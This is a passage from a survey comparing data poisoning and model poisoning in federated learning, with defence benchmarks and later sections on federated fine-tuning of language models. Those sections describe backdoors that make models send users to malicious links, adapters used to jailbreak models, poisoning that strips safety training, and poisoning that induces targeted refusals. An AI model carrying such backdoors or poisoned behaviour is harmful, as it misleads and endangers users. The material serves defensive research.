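The program chooses between the two permitted values with probabilities that make the expected value equal to the true parameter. A data poisoner whose program keeps parameters within the range can therefore raise the expected value to at most $c + r$. A model poisoner can send the upper permitted value every time, and this advantage grows as ε falls and privacy gets stronger. The upper value is 1.2 times as far from $c$ as $c + r$ is when ε is 2.5, 2.2 times as far when ε is 1, and 20 times as far when ε is 0.1.

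The experiments fit this only roughly. For the reversed attack on Fashion-MNIST, where ε was 1, skipping the randomisation raised the error from 48.3% to 87.0%. On CIFAR10, where ε was 2.5, skipping it made almost no difference with the larger network but raised the error by 17 points with a smaller one.

Skipping the noise can also weaken an attack. When three of 20 clients were malicious and the server used Multi-Krum with LDPSGD on Fashion-MNIST, the reversed attack that kept the noise raised the error from 22.4% to 30.6%. The other three attacks left the error almost unchanged. Keeping the noise probably made the malicious updates harder to distinguish from the honest ones.

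Wang, Tong and colleagues then built an attack to get past Multi-Krum. With three malicious clients, it raised the error above 60% under LDPSGD, but the attacker had to intercept every honest client's message.

Most of these tests used weak privacy. LDPSGD used an ε of 13 on Fashion-MNIST and 85 on CIFAR10. An ε of 13 allows one example to change the probability of a message by a factor of more than 400,000. In separate MNIST tests with an ε of about 0.75, compromising 5% to 10% of the clients was enough for a highly effective attack, even against robust aggregation rules.

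## Do the same defences stop both attacks?

A client can skip the privacy noise because the server sees the update but not how the client computed it. Most defences therefore check only the update, so they apply to both attacks, though not equally well. Others check the computation behind the update, which constrains only model poisoning, or the training data, which constrains only data poisoning.

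### Limiting the length of updates

Only a model poisoner can boost its update, and norm bounding limits this by having the server scale down any update that exceeds a set length. A client that trains normally on mislabelled pictures usually sends an update of ordinary length, which the server leaves unchanged.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit on length of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit and made its updates as long as it allowed. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor, but also adding a little random noise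 to every parameter weakened it.

Averaging over 30 equal clients turns an update of length 3 into a shift of 0.1 in the global model, and one of length 2 into a shift of about 0.07. The limit therefore let the model poisoner shift the model only about one and a half times as far as a client that trained normally, though the poisoner could still choose the direction of its update freely.

### Testing how a client's model behaves

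*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of poisoning in the predictions of each client's model. The server gives every client a small set of clean examples, and the client must add copies to its training data. A model that has trained properly on these examples should be confident about their labels.

The server runs each returned model on the clean examples and compares its predictions with those of a reference model. It calculates the mean squared difference across all class probabilities and the average difference in the probability of the correct class. If the reference model assigns 95% to the correct label and the client's model assigns 60%, the difference in correct-class probability is 0.35 for that example. Before federated training begins, the server simulates honest clients and clients under known attacks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by these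 two numbers.

Flipped labels and altered updates can both reduce a model's confidence, so the test can detect both attacks. Unlike Krum and the median, it doesn't rely on most clients being honest. Jiang and colleagues report that FedGuard outperformed earlier defences on three datasets when 90% of clients were malicious and used seven kinds of attack at once.

A backdoor may be harder to detect this way, because a client can learn the clean examples and the trigger together. The classifier also learns from attacks the server already knows how to simulate.

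### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

The benchmark in *SoK* compares 17 defences under the same conditions, using 15 attacks. Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks, including Little Is Enough and Min-Max. Two are data poisoning attacks, label flipping and BadNets, which stamps a trigger on pictures and relabels them. The other five are hybrids, such as model replacement and Neurotoxin, in which the client poisons its data and also interferes with training or with the update. Eleven of the defences come from research on model poisoning and six from research on data poisoning.

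The study tests every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR10, with IID and non-IID data and with one or several local epochs per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients take part in every round, so the setting is closer to federated learning among organisations than among phones.

The table averages results over the attacks, the two kinds of data and the two training methods. It shows the remaining accuracy for model poisoning, where higher is better, and the attack success rate for data poisoning and hybrid attacks, where lower is better.

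| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR10 | Success of data and hybrid attacks, MNIST | Success of data and hybrid attacks, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
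| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Norm bounding helped considerably against model poisoning but hardly at all against the other attacks, which is what we would expect if it mainly stops boosting. Based on what Sun and colleagues found, a tighter limit might have worked better.

Multi-Krum did almost the reverse. On CIFAR10 it cut the success of data and hybrid attacks from 57.9% to 8.6%, but on MNIST it left the model less accurate under model poisoning than the plain average did. Several of the model poisoning attacks keep their updates close to the honest ones, and Multi-Krum favours updates that are close to the others. The median was better against model poisoning but barely reduced the success of the other attacks on CIFAR10. It may have done worse there because it works parameter by parameter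 and can still take some values from a poisoned client, whereas Multi-Krum discards a suspicious client's whole update.

FLTrust had the best accuracy under model poisoning. Its server trains on a small clean dataset, gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own, and scales all client updates to the same length. FLTrust was much less effective against backdoors on CIFAR10, perhaps because a backdoored update can point mostly in the right direction. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates lie furthest out along it. FLAME, which comes from research on backdoors, performed the most evenly of the eight defences across both kinds of attack.

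The type of attack a defence was developed against is a poor guide to which attacks it stops. With either training method, four of the five best defences against data and hybrid attacks came from research on model poisoning. But the scores combine results for BadNets, label flipping and the hybrids, so we can't tell from them which defence is best against hybrids alone.

Among individual attacks, BadNets, which needs access only to the data, surprisingly did better than every hybrid. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded 73.3% of the time on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR10, while the best hybrid on each dataset reached 59.7% and 63.3%. A hybrid attacker could drop the extra steps and do what BadNets does, so controlling the software is not itself a disadvantage. *SoK* attributes the hybrids' weaker results to settings that need tuning for each dataset and training method. The BadNets results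 still show that an attacker without access to the software can get past many of these defences.

### Honest clients that look malicious

Most of the defences did worse on non-IID data. On MNIST with one local epoch, accuracy under model poisoning fell from 94.4% on IID data to 55.0% on non-IID data with FLAME, and from 95.1% to 66.1% with DnC. With FLTrust, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%, but its server had clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data.

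The problem can arise without any attacker. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten clients each hold pictures of a single digit, and one parameter connects a feature found only in 7s to the output for "7". At the start, the model gives every digit a probability of 10%. The client with the 7s sends an update of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for that parameter. The other nine clients send 0 because their pictures lack the feature.

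The average is 0.09, so the model begins to learn to recognise 7s. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, because it discards the 0.9 as the largest value. A server that uses either rule discards the only useful information about 7s in every round. It cannot distinguish this honest update from an attack, since a malicious client could also have sent 0.9.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover honest clients of this kind. The server needs at least two clients known to be honest. It reduces every update to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which the updates differ most, and groups updates that lie close together. The distance between the updates of two known honest clients determines how close updates must be to be grouped.

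Honest outliers would fall outside the main group, so the server generates artificial updates around the group's edge and repeats the grouping. Suppose an update must be within 0.3 of a member to join the group. If three honest updates lie at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on a line, a fourth at 1.8 is too far away to join them. Artificial updates at 1.4 and 1.6 close the gap, and the fourth joins the group. The server then discards the artificial updates and averages the real ones.

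A malicious update at 1.8 would be accepted in the same way. Zhang and colleagues rely on malicious updates usually differing more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other. Attacks such as Little Is Enough are designed to avoid this difference. Zhang and colleagues designed the filter to stop model poisoning, and they assume that attackers do not alter their data. But the filter uses only the positions of the updates, so it would treat an update computed from flipped labels in the same way.

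### When plain averaging is better

A robust rule can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop if honest clients differ enough. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens for attacks in which the poisoned clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol.

Their analysis compares two distances. Let ξ be the greatest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, so ξ is larger when client data is less alike. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and the same honest average. The share of poisoned clients is δ. They measure error by the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss, which would be zero at the best model. After long training, plain averaging leaves an error of at most the order of

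$$\delta^2 A^2$$

while a robust rule leaves at most the order of

$$\rho^2 \xi^2$$

Here ρ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest average, as a multiple of the distance ξ. No algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$, again because the server can't tell a poisoned client from an honest one with unusual data.

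Averaging therefore does better than a robust rule only when $A$ is no larger than the order of ξ, and it then reaches the lower limit. With IID data, ξ is close to zero but $A$ isn't, so a robust rule has the better guarantee.

$A$ is bounded when the attacker only falsifies labels. In softmax regression, a classifier without hidden layers, the gradient from one example is at most twice as long as the input, whatever the label. If every honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, ξ is as large as $A$ up to a constant factor, and the condition holds. The result does not carry over to model poisoning, because a model poisoner can make $A$ as large as it likes, and the error under plain averaging grows with $A$.

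When the condition holds, the upper bound on the trimmed mean's error is larger than the one for averaging by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, ignoring other constants. The factor is about 1.6 when 10% of clients are poisoned and 25 when 40% are. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't show that the trimmed mean always does worse.

The experiments show how much the condition matters. Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which flipped labels by changing each digit *b* to 9 − *b*. A parameter β sets how evenly the classes are spread across clients, and smaller values make the clients' data less alike. The table shows accuracy for three values of β, with none or all of the poisoned client's labels flipped. Among the defences, centred clipping limits how far each update lies from the previous round's result, FABA removes updates far from the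 mean, and LFighter looks for clusters of label flippers.

| β | Labels flipped | Average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
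| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

At β = 0.01, averaging gave the best accuracy with and without the attack. Yet the attack lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, at least as much as for any of the robust rules, while LFighter lost only 5.2. Averaging still came out ahead because the robust rules were 3 to 14.5 points less accurate even without the attack. It was therefore "more robust" only in the sense that its final model was more accurate.

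The advice to use the average can be badly wrong in the middle of the range. At β = 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points when the client flipped all its labels, partly because a client that flips everything is easy to recognise. When the client flipped only 60% of its labels, averaging reached 93.7% accuracy and FABA reached 90.0%, compared with FABA's 94.3% when all the labels were flipped.

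An operator could use this result only if it knew how unevenly the data was spread across clients and that nobody could alter an update. It can't inspect the clients' data to measure the unevenness, and it would have to check the computation to rule out altered updates.

### Updates the server can't see

Plain averaging also has the advantage of working with secure aggregation, which hides each client's update. FedGuard, EnCAgg, Krum and the median all need access to individual updates, so an operator that wants these defences has to give up some privacy or find a way to check updates without seeing them.

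One such way is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the round with ten clients, each client could send its masked number with a proof that the hidden value lies between −1 and 1. The client that wants to send −19 can't produce a valid proof, so the server can leave it out without learning what anyone else sent. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 using such proofs to enforce norm bounding under secure aggregation, but said that an efficient version was still a research problem.

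*No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system with a more elaborate filter. Each client compares its model with the previous global model, layer by layer, and proves that the result satisfies the filter. The server adds up only the models with valid proofs. It doesn't need clean data, because the previous global model serves as the reference. The protocol also identifies clients that sabotage the aggregation, for instance by sending inconsistent messages. An earlier system, RoFL, could detect such sabotage but not identify the client responsible. Xing and colleagues report that their filter is effective against both data poisoning and model poisoning, with reasonable computing time.

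The global model serves as the reference because every client has it and can prove something about its own update relative to it, whereas whether a client's value is the median depends on what all the others sent. Other designs compare encrypted updates with the help of a second server, which protects privacy only if the two servers don't collude.

### Proving that the client really trained

Xing and colleagues' proof establishes that an update passes a filter, not that it came from training. A model poisoner can still invent an update, as long as the filter accepts it. A *proof of correct training* would have to establish more. If $T$ is the official training program, the client would prove that it knows a dataset $D$ for which

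$$\Delta = T(D, w_t) - w_t$$

A perfect proof of training would force each client to compute its update by running the training program on some dataset, which is the constraint that defines data poisoning. Boosted updates, reversed gradients and made-up numbers would fail the check unless some dataset happened to produce the same update. A client with flipped labels would always pass, because it did run the program on its data. The proof would therefore limit a model poisoner to data poisoning, but it would not stop data poisoning itself.

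The proof's benefit depends on how much stronger model poisoning was than data poisoning without it. In linear regression with unrestricted data, the proof doesn't help, because the client that wanted to send −19 can train on an example that produces it. The proof would have helped far more in the tests Bouaziz and colleagues ran with Adam, where poisoned images couldn't reproduce the damage done by malicious gradients.

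If the client can choose the order in which the program reads its examples, it can put the poisoned ones last, which made backdoors more successful in experiments by Zawad and colleagues. The proof would therefore have to show that the program used an order the client didn't choose. It should also tie the client to a dataset fixed in advance, because otherwise the client could design new poison for each global model it receives. Finally, it should show that the inputs and the number of examples are within set limits.

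*Trusted hardware* can enforce the same rule without a mathematical proof. Part of the processor runs the training program where the device's owner can't alter it, and the chip produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, of which program ran. Such hardware could also hide the global model from the owner, which a proof can't do if the client has to run the training itself. An attacker would then be unable to control the update or see the model. Attestation would also make fake clients more expensive, since an emulated phone has no genuine chip to produce the signature. All of this depends on the hardware being secure against someone with physical access to it.

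A weaker arrangement puts the trusted hardware on the server. In DiverseFL, which Prakash and colleagues proposed in 2022, each client sends a few representative examples to a protected part of the server before training, and the server uses them to estimate what the client's update should look like. Jiang and colleagues count it among the defences based on trusted data. Checking an update against the client's own examples is fairer to honest clients with unusual data than checking it against other clients' updates. But clients must hand over some private examples, and if a client's examples are as poisoned as the rest of its data, its update will match the server's estimate.

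Checking clients' computation could make plain averaging reasonable again. If every client must run the official program on inputs of limited size, and all clients have equal weight in the average, no single client can change the result much. The server could then use secure aggregation and would not discard unusual updates from honest clients. Backdoor attacks would still be possible, since they don't need a large update.

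### Checking the data

Only a check on the data can catch a false label directly. Sun and colleagues noted that many defences against backdoors in ordinary machine learning require careful examination of the training data, or full control of the training process, and may not apply in federated learning. On a phone, any such check has to run on the device, as does the protected routine in *AntiFLipper*, which checks a client's labels against the global model. Against a model poisoner, that routine needs the same trusted hardware as the training program.

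Organisations have more options. A hospital can compare a sample of its labels with the original records, or ask a second doctor to read the scans, without sending anything to the server. This protects the group from patients or suppliers who provide bad data, but not from the hospital itself, which could pass an inspection of its records and then send an update unrelated to them. The other members would need an outside auditor to inspect the data, and a proof or attestation that the update came from the same data. Even then, clean-label poison could get through, because every label the auditor checked would be correct.

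## Does the difference persist when clients fine-tune a language model?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, whose training examples have labels that someone could check. Text written for a language model often has no single correct answer, so a bad example is harder to recognise.

In *federated instruction tuning*, clients start from a language model that a developer has already trained on large amounts of text. Each client holds pairs of instructions and responses, such as customer questions and staff answers, and trains the model to produce the responses. The clients are usually organisations, so the setting is cross-silo.

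### Training only an adapter

A language model has billions of parameters, too many for clients to retrain and send every round. Most systems use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the client learns a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and a matrix $B$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapted model then uses

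$$W + AB$$

in place of $W$. The rank $r$ is small. If $d$ and $k$ are 4,096 and $r$ is 4, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 32,768, or 512 times fewer. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Clients send only $A$ and $B$, and the server typically averages each of them separately.

A model poisoner can therefore alter the adapter but not the frozen model. A data poisoner's training program has the same restriction, so the restriction alone doesn't narrow the gap between the two attacks. It also offers little protection. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024), less than 1% of the parameters were trainable, but malicious clients still got the model to answer harmful prompts up to 80% of the time. The adapter also gives a model poisoner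 another weakness to exploit. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that servers tend to check $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product affects the model.

When clients fine-tune a language model, data poisoning changes mainly because the attacker can use another language model to write any amount of fluent poisoned text. Training only an adapter may also make the poison more effective. In *PoisonForge* (2026), poisoning succeeded 43.1% of the time when training changed only an adapter, but 4.7% when it changed the whole model. The proposed explanation is that full training spreads the poison's influence over many more parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success in fine-tuning depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so adding clean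 data gives little protection. Both papers studied centralised training, so their results may not carry over to federated learning, where the server averages adapters that clients trained separately.

### Poison scattered among honest clients

An attacker who can plant text in training data may not need to control any client. Companies train on users' conversations, crowdsourced answers and third-party datasets, and one attacker can contribute to several of these sources. Many honest clients then train on the poisoned text. A model poisoner would have to compromise each client's software to reach as many.

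Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, found that spreading poisoned data across more clients made a backdoor much more effective. They used ten clients and a backdoor triggered by a word in the question. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, it worked more than 70% of the time, with half as much poisoned data in total as in the four-client case.

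In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this situation. They assume that the server and all the clients are honest and that the attacker can only supply data. Their main tests divided each of four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's examples, which was about 20 out of 200 for three of the datasets. The clients trained rank-4 adapters for 100 rounds. Three of the four attacks inserted trigger words or a trigger sentence, and the fourth used a biblical writing style as the trigger. In every case, the attacker wanted the model to tell the user to click a malicious link.

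The defence, also called ProtegoFed, runs once before training and has three steps:

1. Each client computes the gradient of every example for one adapter matrix in the model's last layer. It converts the gradient into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. A backdoor links many different inputs to one output, and this simple pattern shows up mainly in the low frequencies. The client groups examples with similar frequencies and sends the server the average of the largest group, its *centre*.
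2. The server groups the clients' centres in the same way, averages the largest group and sends the result back as a global centre.
3. Each client adds the global centre to its own examples as an extra point and repeats the grouping. It keeps the examples in the group that contains the global centre and discards the others.

The second step is for clients whose data is mostly poisoned. Such a client's largest group consists of poisoned examples, so the client, working alone, would keep those and discard the clean data. In the test where the poison was spread most unevenly, clients found about half of the poisoned examples without the global centre and nearly all of them with it.

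The table shows attack success rates for one trigger per dataset. FreqFed is a robust aggregation method that compares the frequency components of whole updates.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FreqFed | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, inserted words | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA, inserted sentence | 94% | 92% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 0% |
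| CoQA, combination of words | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| NQ, biblical style | 99% | 19% | 9% | 8% | 20% | 0% |

ProtegoFed reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations and found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. When none of the data was poisoned, using it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The robust aggregation rules mostly failed because they are designed to detect a minority of unusual updates, and here every client had the same share of poisoned data. Any update Krum selects therefore contains the backdoor. In the experiments of Zhao, Hu and Liu, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed when more than half did. Their abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which suggests a broader failure than these results show.

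ProtegoFed sometimes discards a lot of clean data. Judging by the reported scores, nearly half of the examples it discarded with Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, were clean, although accuracy did not fall. The defence also fails when the same poison dominates the data at most clients, because the global centre then represents the poison. The server has to see each client's centre, so secure aggregation can't hide the centres, though it could still hide the updates during training.

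Zhao and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade the filter by linking a single trigger to four different outputs. The filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. The test therefore doesn't show how well the filter would perform against an attack that both evades it and works.

### When some clients are malicious too

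An attacker who controls a client's software can make it skip the filter, as well as clipping or privacy noise. Zhao and colleagues tested this with malicious clients that sent false centres, kept their poisoned data and trained on it. With 40% of the clients malicious, the honest ones still found over 99% of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked 40% of the time because the malicious clients' updates still carried it.

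FreqFed alone didn't stop the backdoor either, because the honest clients' updates also contained it. Using both defences reduced the success rate to zero. Once the honest clients had removed the poison from their data, the malicious updates were an unusual minority, which FreqFed can detect. In this experiment, the operator needed both a check on the honest clients' data and a check on the malicious clients' updates.

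### Weakening a model's safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that safety training. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested whether a minority of clients could undo it for everyone. Three of ten clients trained on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. These three ran the ordinary training program, so the attack is data poisoning. A separate language model then judged how often the global model responded safely to harmful requests.

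*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on newer models. The table shows the share of safe responses in both studies, with the same two datasets and 30% malicious clients.

| | Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Tao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Attack, plain average | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Attack, best existing defence | 27.9% | 20.6% |
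| Attack, the study's own best defence | 84.2% | 77.1% |

The first study tested six existing defences and the second tested seven, including Krum or Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and DnC. All of them compare or combine the clients' updates, and none came close to restoring safety. The attack hardly changed the Llama 2 model's helpfulness score on ordinary requests, so an operator that tested only helpfulness would have missed the attack.

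Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the updates and found no clusters, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero. They attribute this to similar training goals, since both honest and malicious clients teach the model to answer questions in detail, with ordinary questions for the honest clients and harmful ones for the malicious clients.

The main test also gave these defences few updates to compare, because the server selected only three clients per round. With three updates and one expected attacker, Krum as defined earlier has $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ neighbours for scoring each update. Malicious clients would also be in the majority in about 18% of rounds. However, Krum and DnC also failed in tests with 50 and 100 clients, so the small rounds can't fully explain the failures.

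Tao and colleagues showed that the malicious updates can still be distinguished from honest ones. Before federated training, they trained a simple classifier on adapter updates labelled as honest or malicious. During federated training, the server uses the classifier's output to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a small, consistent difference that a comparison of whole updates would miss. However, the server needs examples of the attack in advance.

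The best version of this defence also relies on the client's cooperation, because each client trains a second adapter used only for detection. A model poisoner could submit a benign-looking one. A version that examines only the client's final update avoids this problem, but it restored safety to 66.0%, compared with 77.1% for the best version.

Ye and colleagues had the server train the finished model on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful responses, rather than try to identify the malicious clients. This raised the model's safety above its level without the attack. The repair doesn't depend on whether the damage came through data or altered updates, but the operator must know what kind of damage to repair. A similar repair by Li and colleagues cut attack success below 10% but significantly reduced accuracy on the task the clients were training for.

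### A direct comparison

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) appears to be the only study that directly compares the two attacks in this setting. Its attack makes a model refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic or group of people, which could amount to censorship or discrimination. The data poisoner trains on examples of such refusals. The model poisoner also uses poisoned data, but changes the training objective so that errors on the targeted requests count more.

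When 10% of clients were malicious, Llama 2 7B refused an average of 58.75% of targeted requests across four topics after data poisoning and 66.25% after model poisoning. The next table shows refusal rates for one topic, a political party, with two malicious clients out of ten. Mesas and AlignIns are methods for filtering out suspicious updates.

| Defence | Targeted topic, data poisoning | Targeted topic, model poisoning | Other topics, data poisoning | Other topics, model poisoning |
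|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 13% | 2% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% | 11% | 2% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% | 10% | 3% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% | 8.5% | 5% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% | 7% | 4% |

No defence stopped either attack. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that the model can already refuse requests, so extending refusals to a new topic takes only a small change. The malicious updates were closer to the previous global model than the honest ones were, so Multi-Krum has no basis for discarding them.

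Model poisoning was 3 or 4 points more successful on the targeted topic, a much smaller gap than in the image experiments. Its clearer advantage was that it affected other topics less. Without a defence, model poisoning made the model refuse 2% of requests on other topics, while data poisoning made it refuse 13%, which users might notice.

This is weak evidence that the two attacks are nearly equal on language models, because the model poisoner used so little of its freedom: it didn't boost its update or set the adapter's weights directly. Counting an example's error five times has much the same effect as putting five copies of the example in the dataset, which a data poisoner can do. The altered objective also treats refusal as a yes-or-no outcome, so the match isn't exact, but the experiment mostly compares two ways of emphasising the same poisoned text. A fairer test would give the model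 poisoner a boosted or optimised adapter and the data poisoner equally well-chosen text, using the same model and clients.

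## Why does the literature treat the two attacks separately?

Direct comparisons like the one by Al Mamun and colleagues are rare, partly because the two attacks come from different fields, whose researchers brought their own habits to federated learning. Data poisoning comes from research on the security of centrally trained models, while model poisoning draws on distributed computing, where engineers worried about machines that fail in unpredictable ways.

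### One bad example in a hundred

Poisoning is about ten years older than federated learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces poisoning to attacks on a computer worm detector in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The attacker can't alter the existing training data but can add new examples, for example by sending malware to a decoy system that collects it. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label, then changes the copy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases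 the classifier's error on a separate set of data.

Biggio and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, adding one optimised image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a random label flip did. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and all the training data. They tested the method experimentally but did not prove that it finds the most harmful example.

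Data poisoning was therefore untargeted at first. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), defines the attacker's goal as making the model misclassify as many samples as possible. Data poisoning became associated with backdoors in 2017, with BadNets.

### Workers that may send anything

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked how to train a model on many machines when some of them fail. They had computing clusters in mind, and mentioned that Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier. In their setting, each of $n$ workers sends a gradient at every step, and up to $f$ of them may send anything. These Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see what the others send and can collude.

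Their first result is that no weighted average can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. If the server gives worker $i$'s vector $V_i$ the weight $\lambda_i$, the last worker can make the result equal any vector $U$ by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

With ten equal weights and nine honest workers each sending +1, this gives 10*a* − 9, the formula from the round with ten clients. Model replacement, published a year later, uses the same algebra.

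Two colluding workers can defeat a server that chooses the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight of ten workers send +1 and the two Byzantine workers send −17 and −1. The average of all ten is −1, and the value nearest the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −1. Krum counts only the distances from each worker's vector to its nearest neighbours, six in this case, so the −17 has no influence and the server picks +1.

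Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient if $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest gradients are similar enough. The similarity condition is demanding. With 50 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be below about 8% of the true gradient's length. With 23 Byzantine workers, the most the theorem allows, the limit is about 0.8%. Larger batches bring the honest gradients closer together, but the true gradient shrinks as training converges, which makes the condition harder to meet.

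Later work tried to raise the number of Byzantine workers that a rule can tolerate. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies Multi-Krum so that it works whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine ($f < n/2$), the highest threshold possible. The modified rule tolerates one more Byzantine worker than the original, 24 out of 50 instead of 23. This interest in thresholds helps explain why many simulations assume a large share of malicious workers.

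### What each line brought with it

Bhagoji and colleagues used the new term in the title of a 2018 workshop paper, *Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, and presented a longer study, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, at a conference in 2019. Both they and Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied attackers who could send arbitrary updates, as Byzantine workers can, but who aimed to cause chosen errors in a model that otherwise worked. Fang and colleagues then studied attackers with the same ability who aimed to lower overall accuracy, which was closer to the original Byzantine concern. The term "model poisoning" came to cover both goals.

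The table compares the two lines. The rows on current goals, measures and training follow *SoK*, the 2025 benchmark.

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original concern | Errors on new inputs | Training that fails to converge |
| Usual goal in federated learning | Backdoors and other targeted errors | Lower overall accuracy |
| Usual measure | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
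| Attacker's share in the early work | One example added to 100 | Just under half of the workers |
| Early evidence | Experiments | Proofs about defences |
| Usual training between reports | Several steps | One step |

*SoK* attributes the last row of the table to effectiveness, because in its tests model poisoning did more harm when clients reported after every step, while most data poisoning did more harm when clients took several steps before reporting. A simpler explanation is that the proof for Krum assumed one gradient per worker per step, and many later attacks targeted Krum and similar rules. *SoK* also claims that all model poisoning attacks were designed for one-step training, but its own list includes an exception, the attack by Fang and colleagues.

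The share of clients that are malicious is sometimes confused with the share of examples that are poisoned. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that 3% malicious clients can reduce accuracy by 11%, and credit the finding to Steinhardt and colleagues. But Steinhardt and colleagues studied poisoned examples in a central dataset, not malicious clients.

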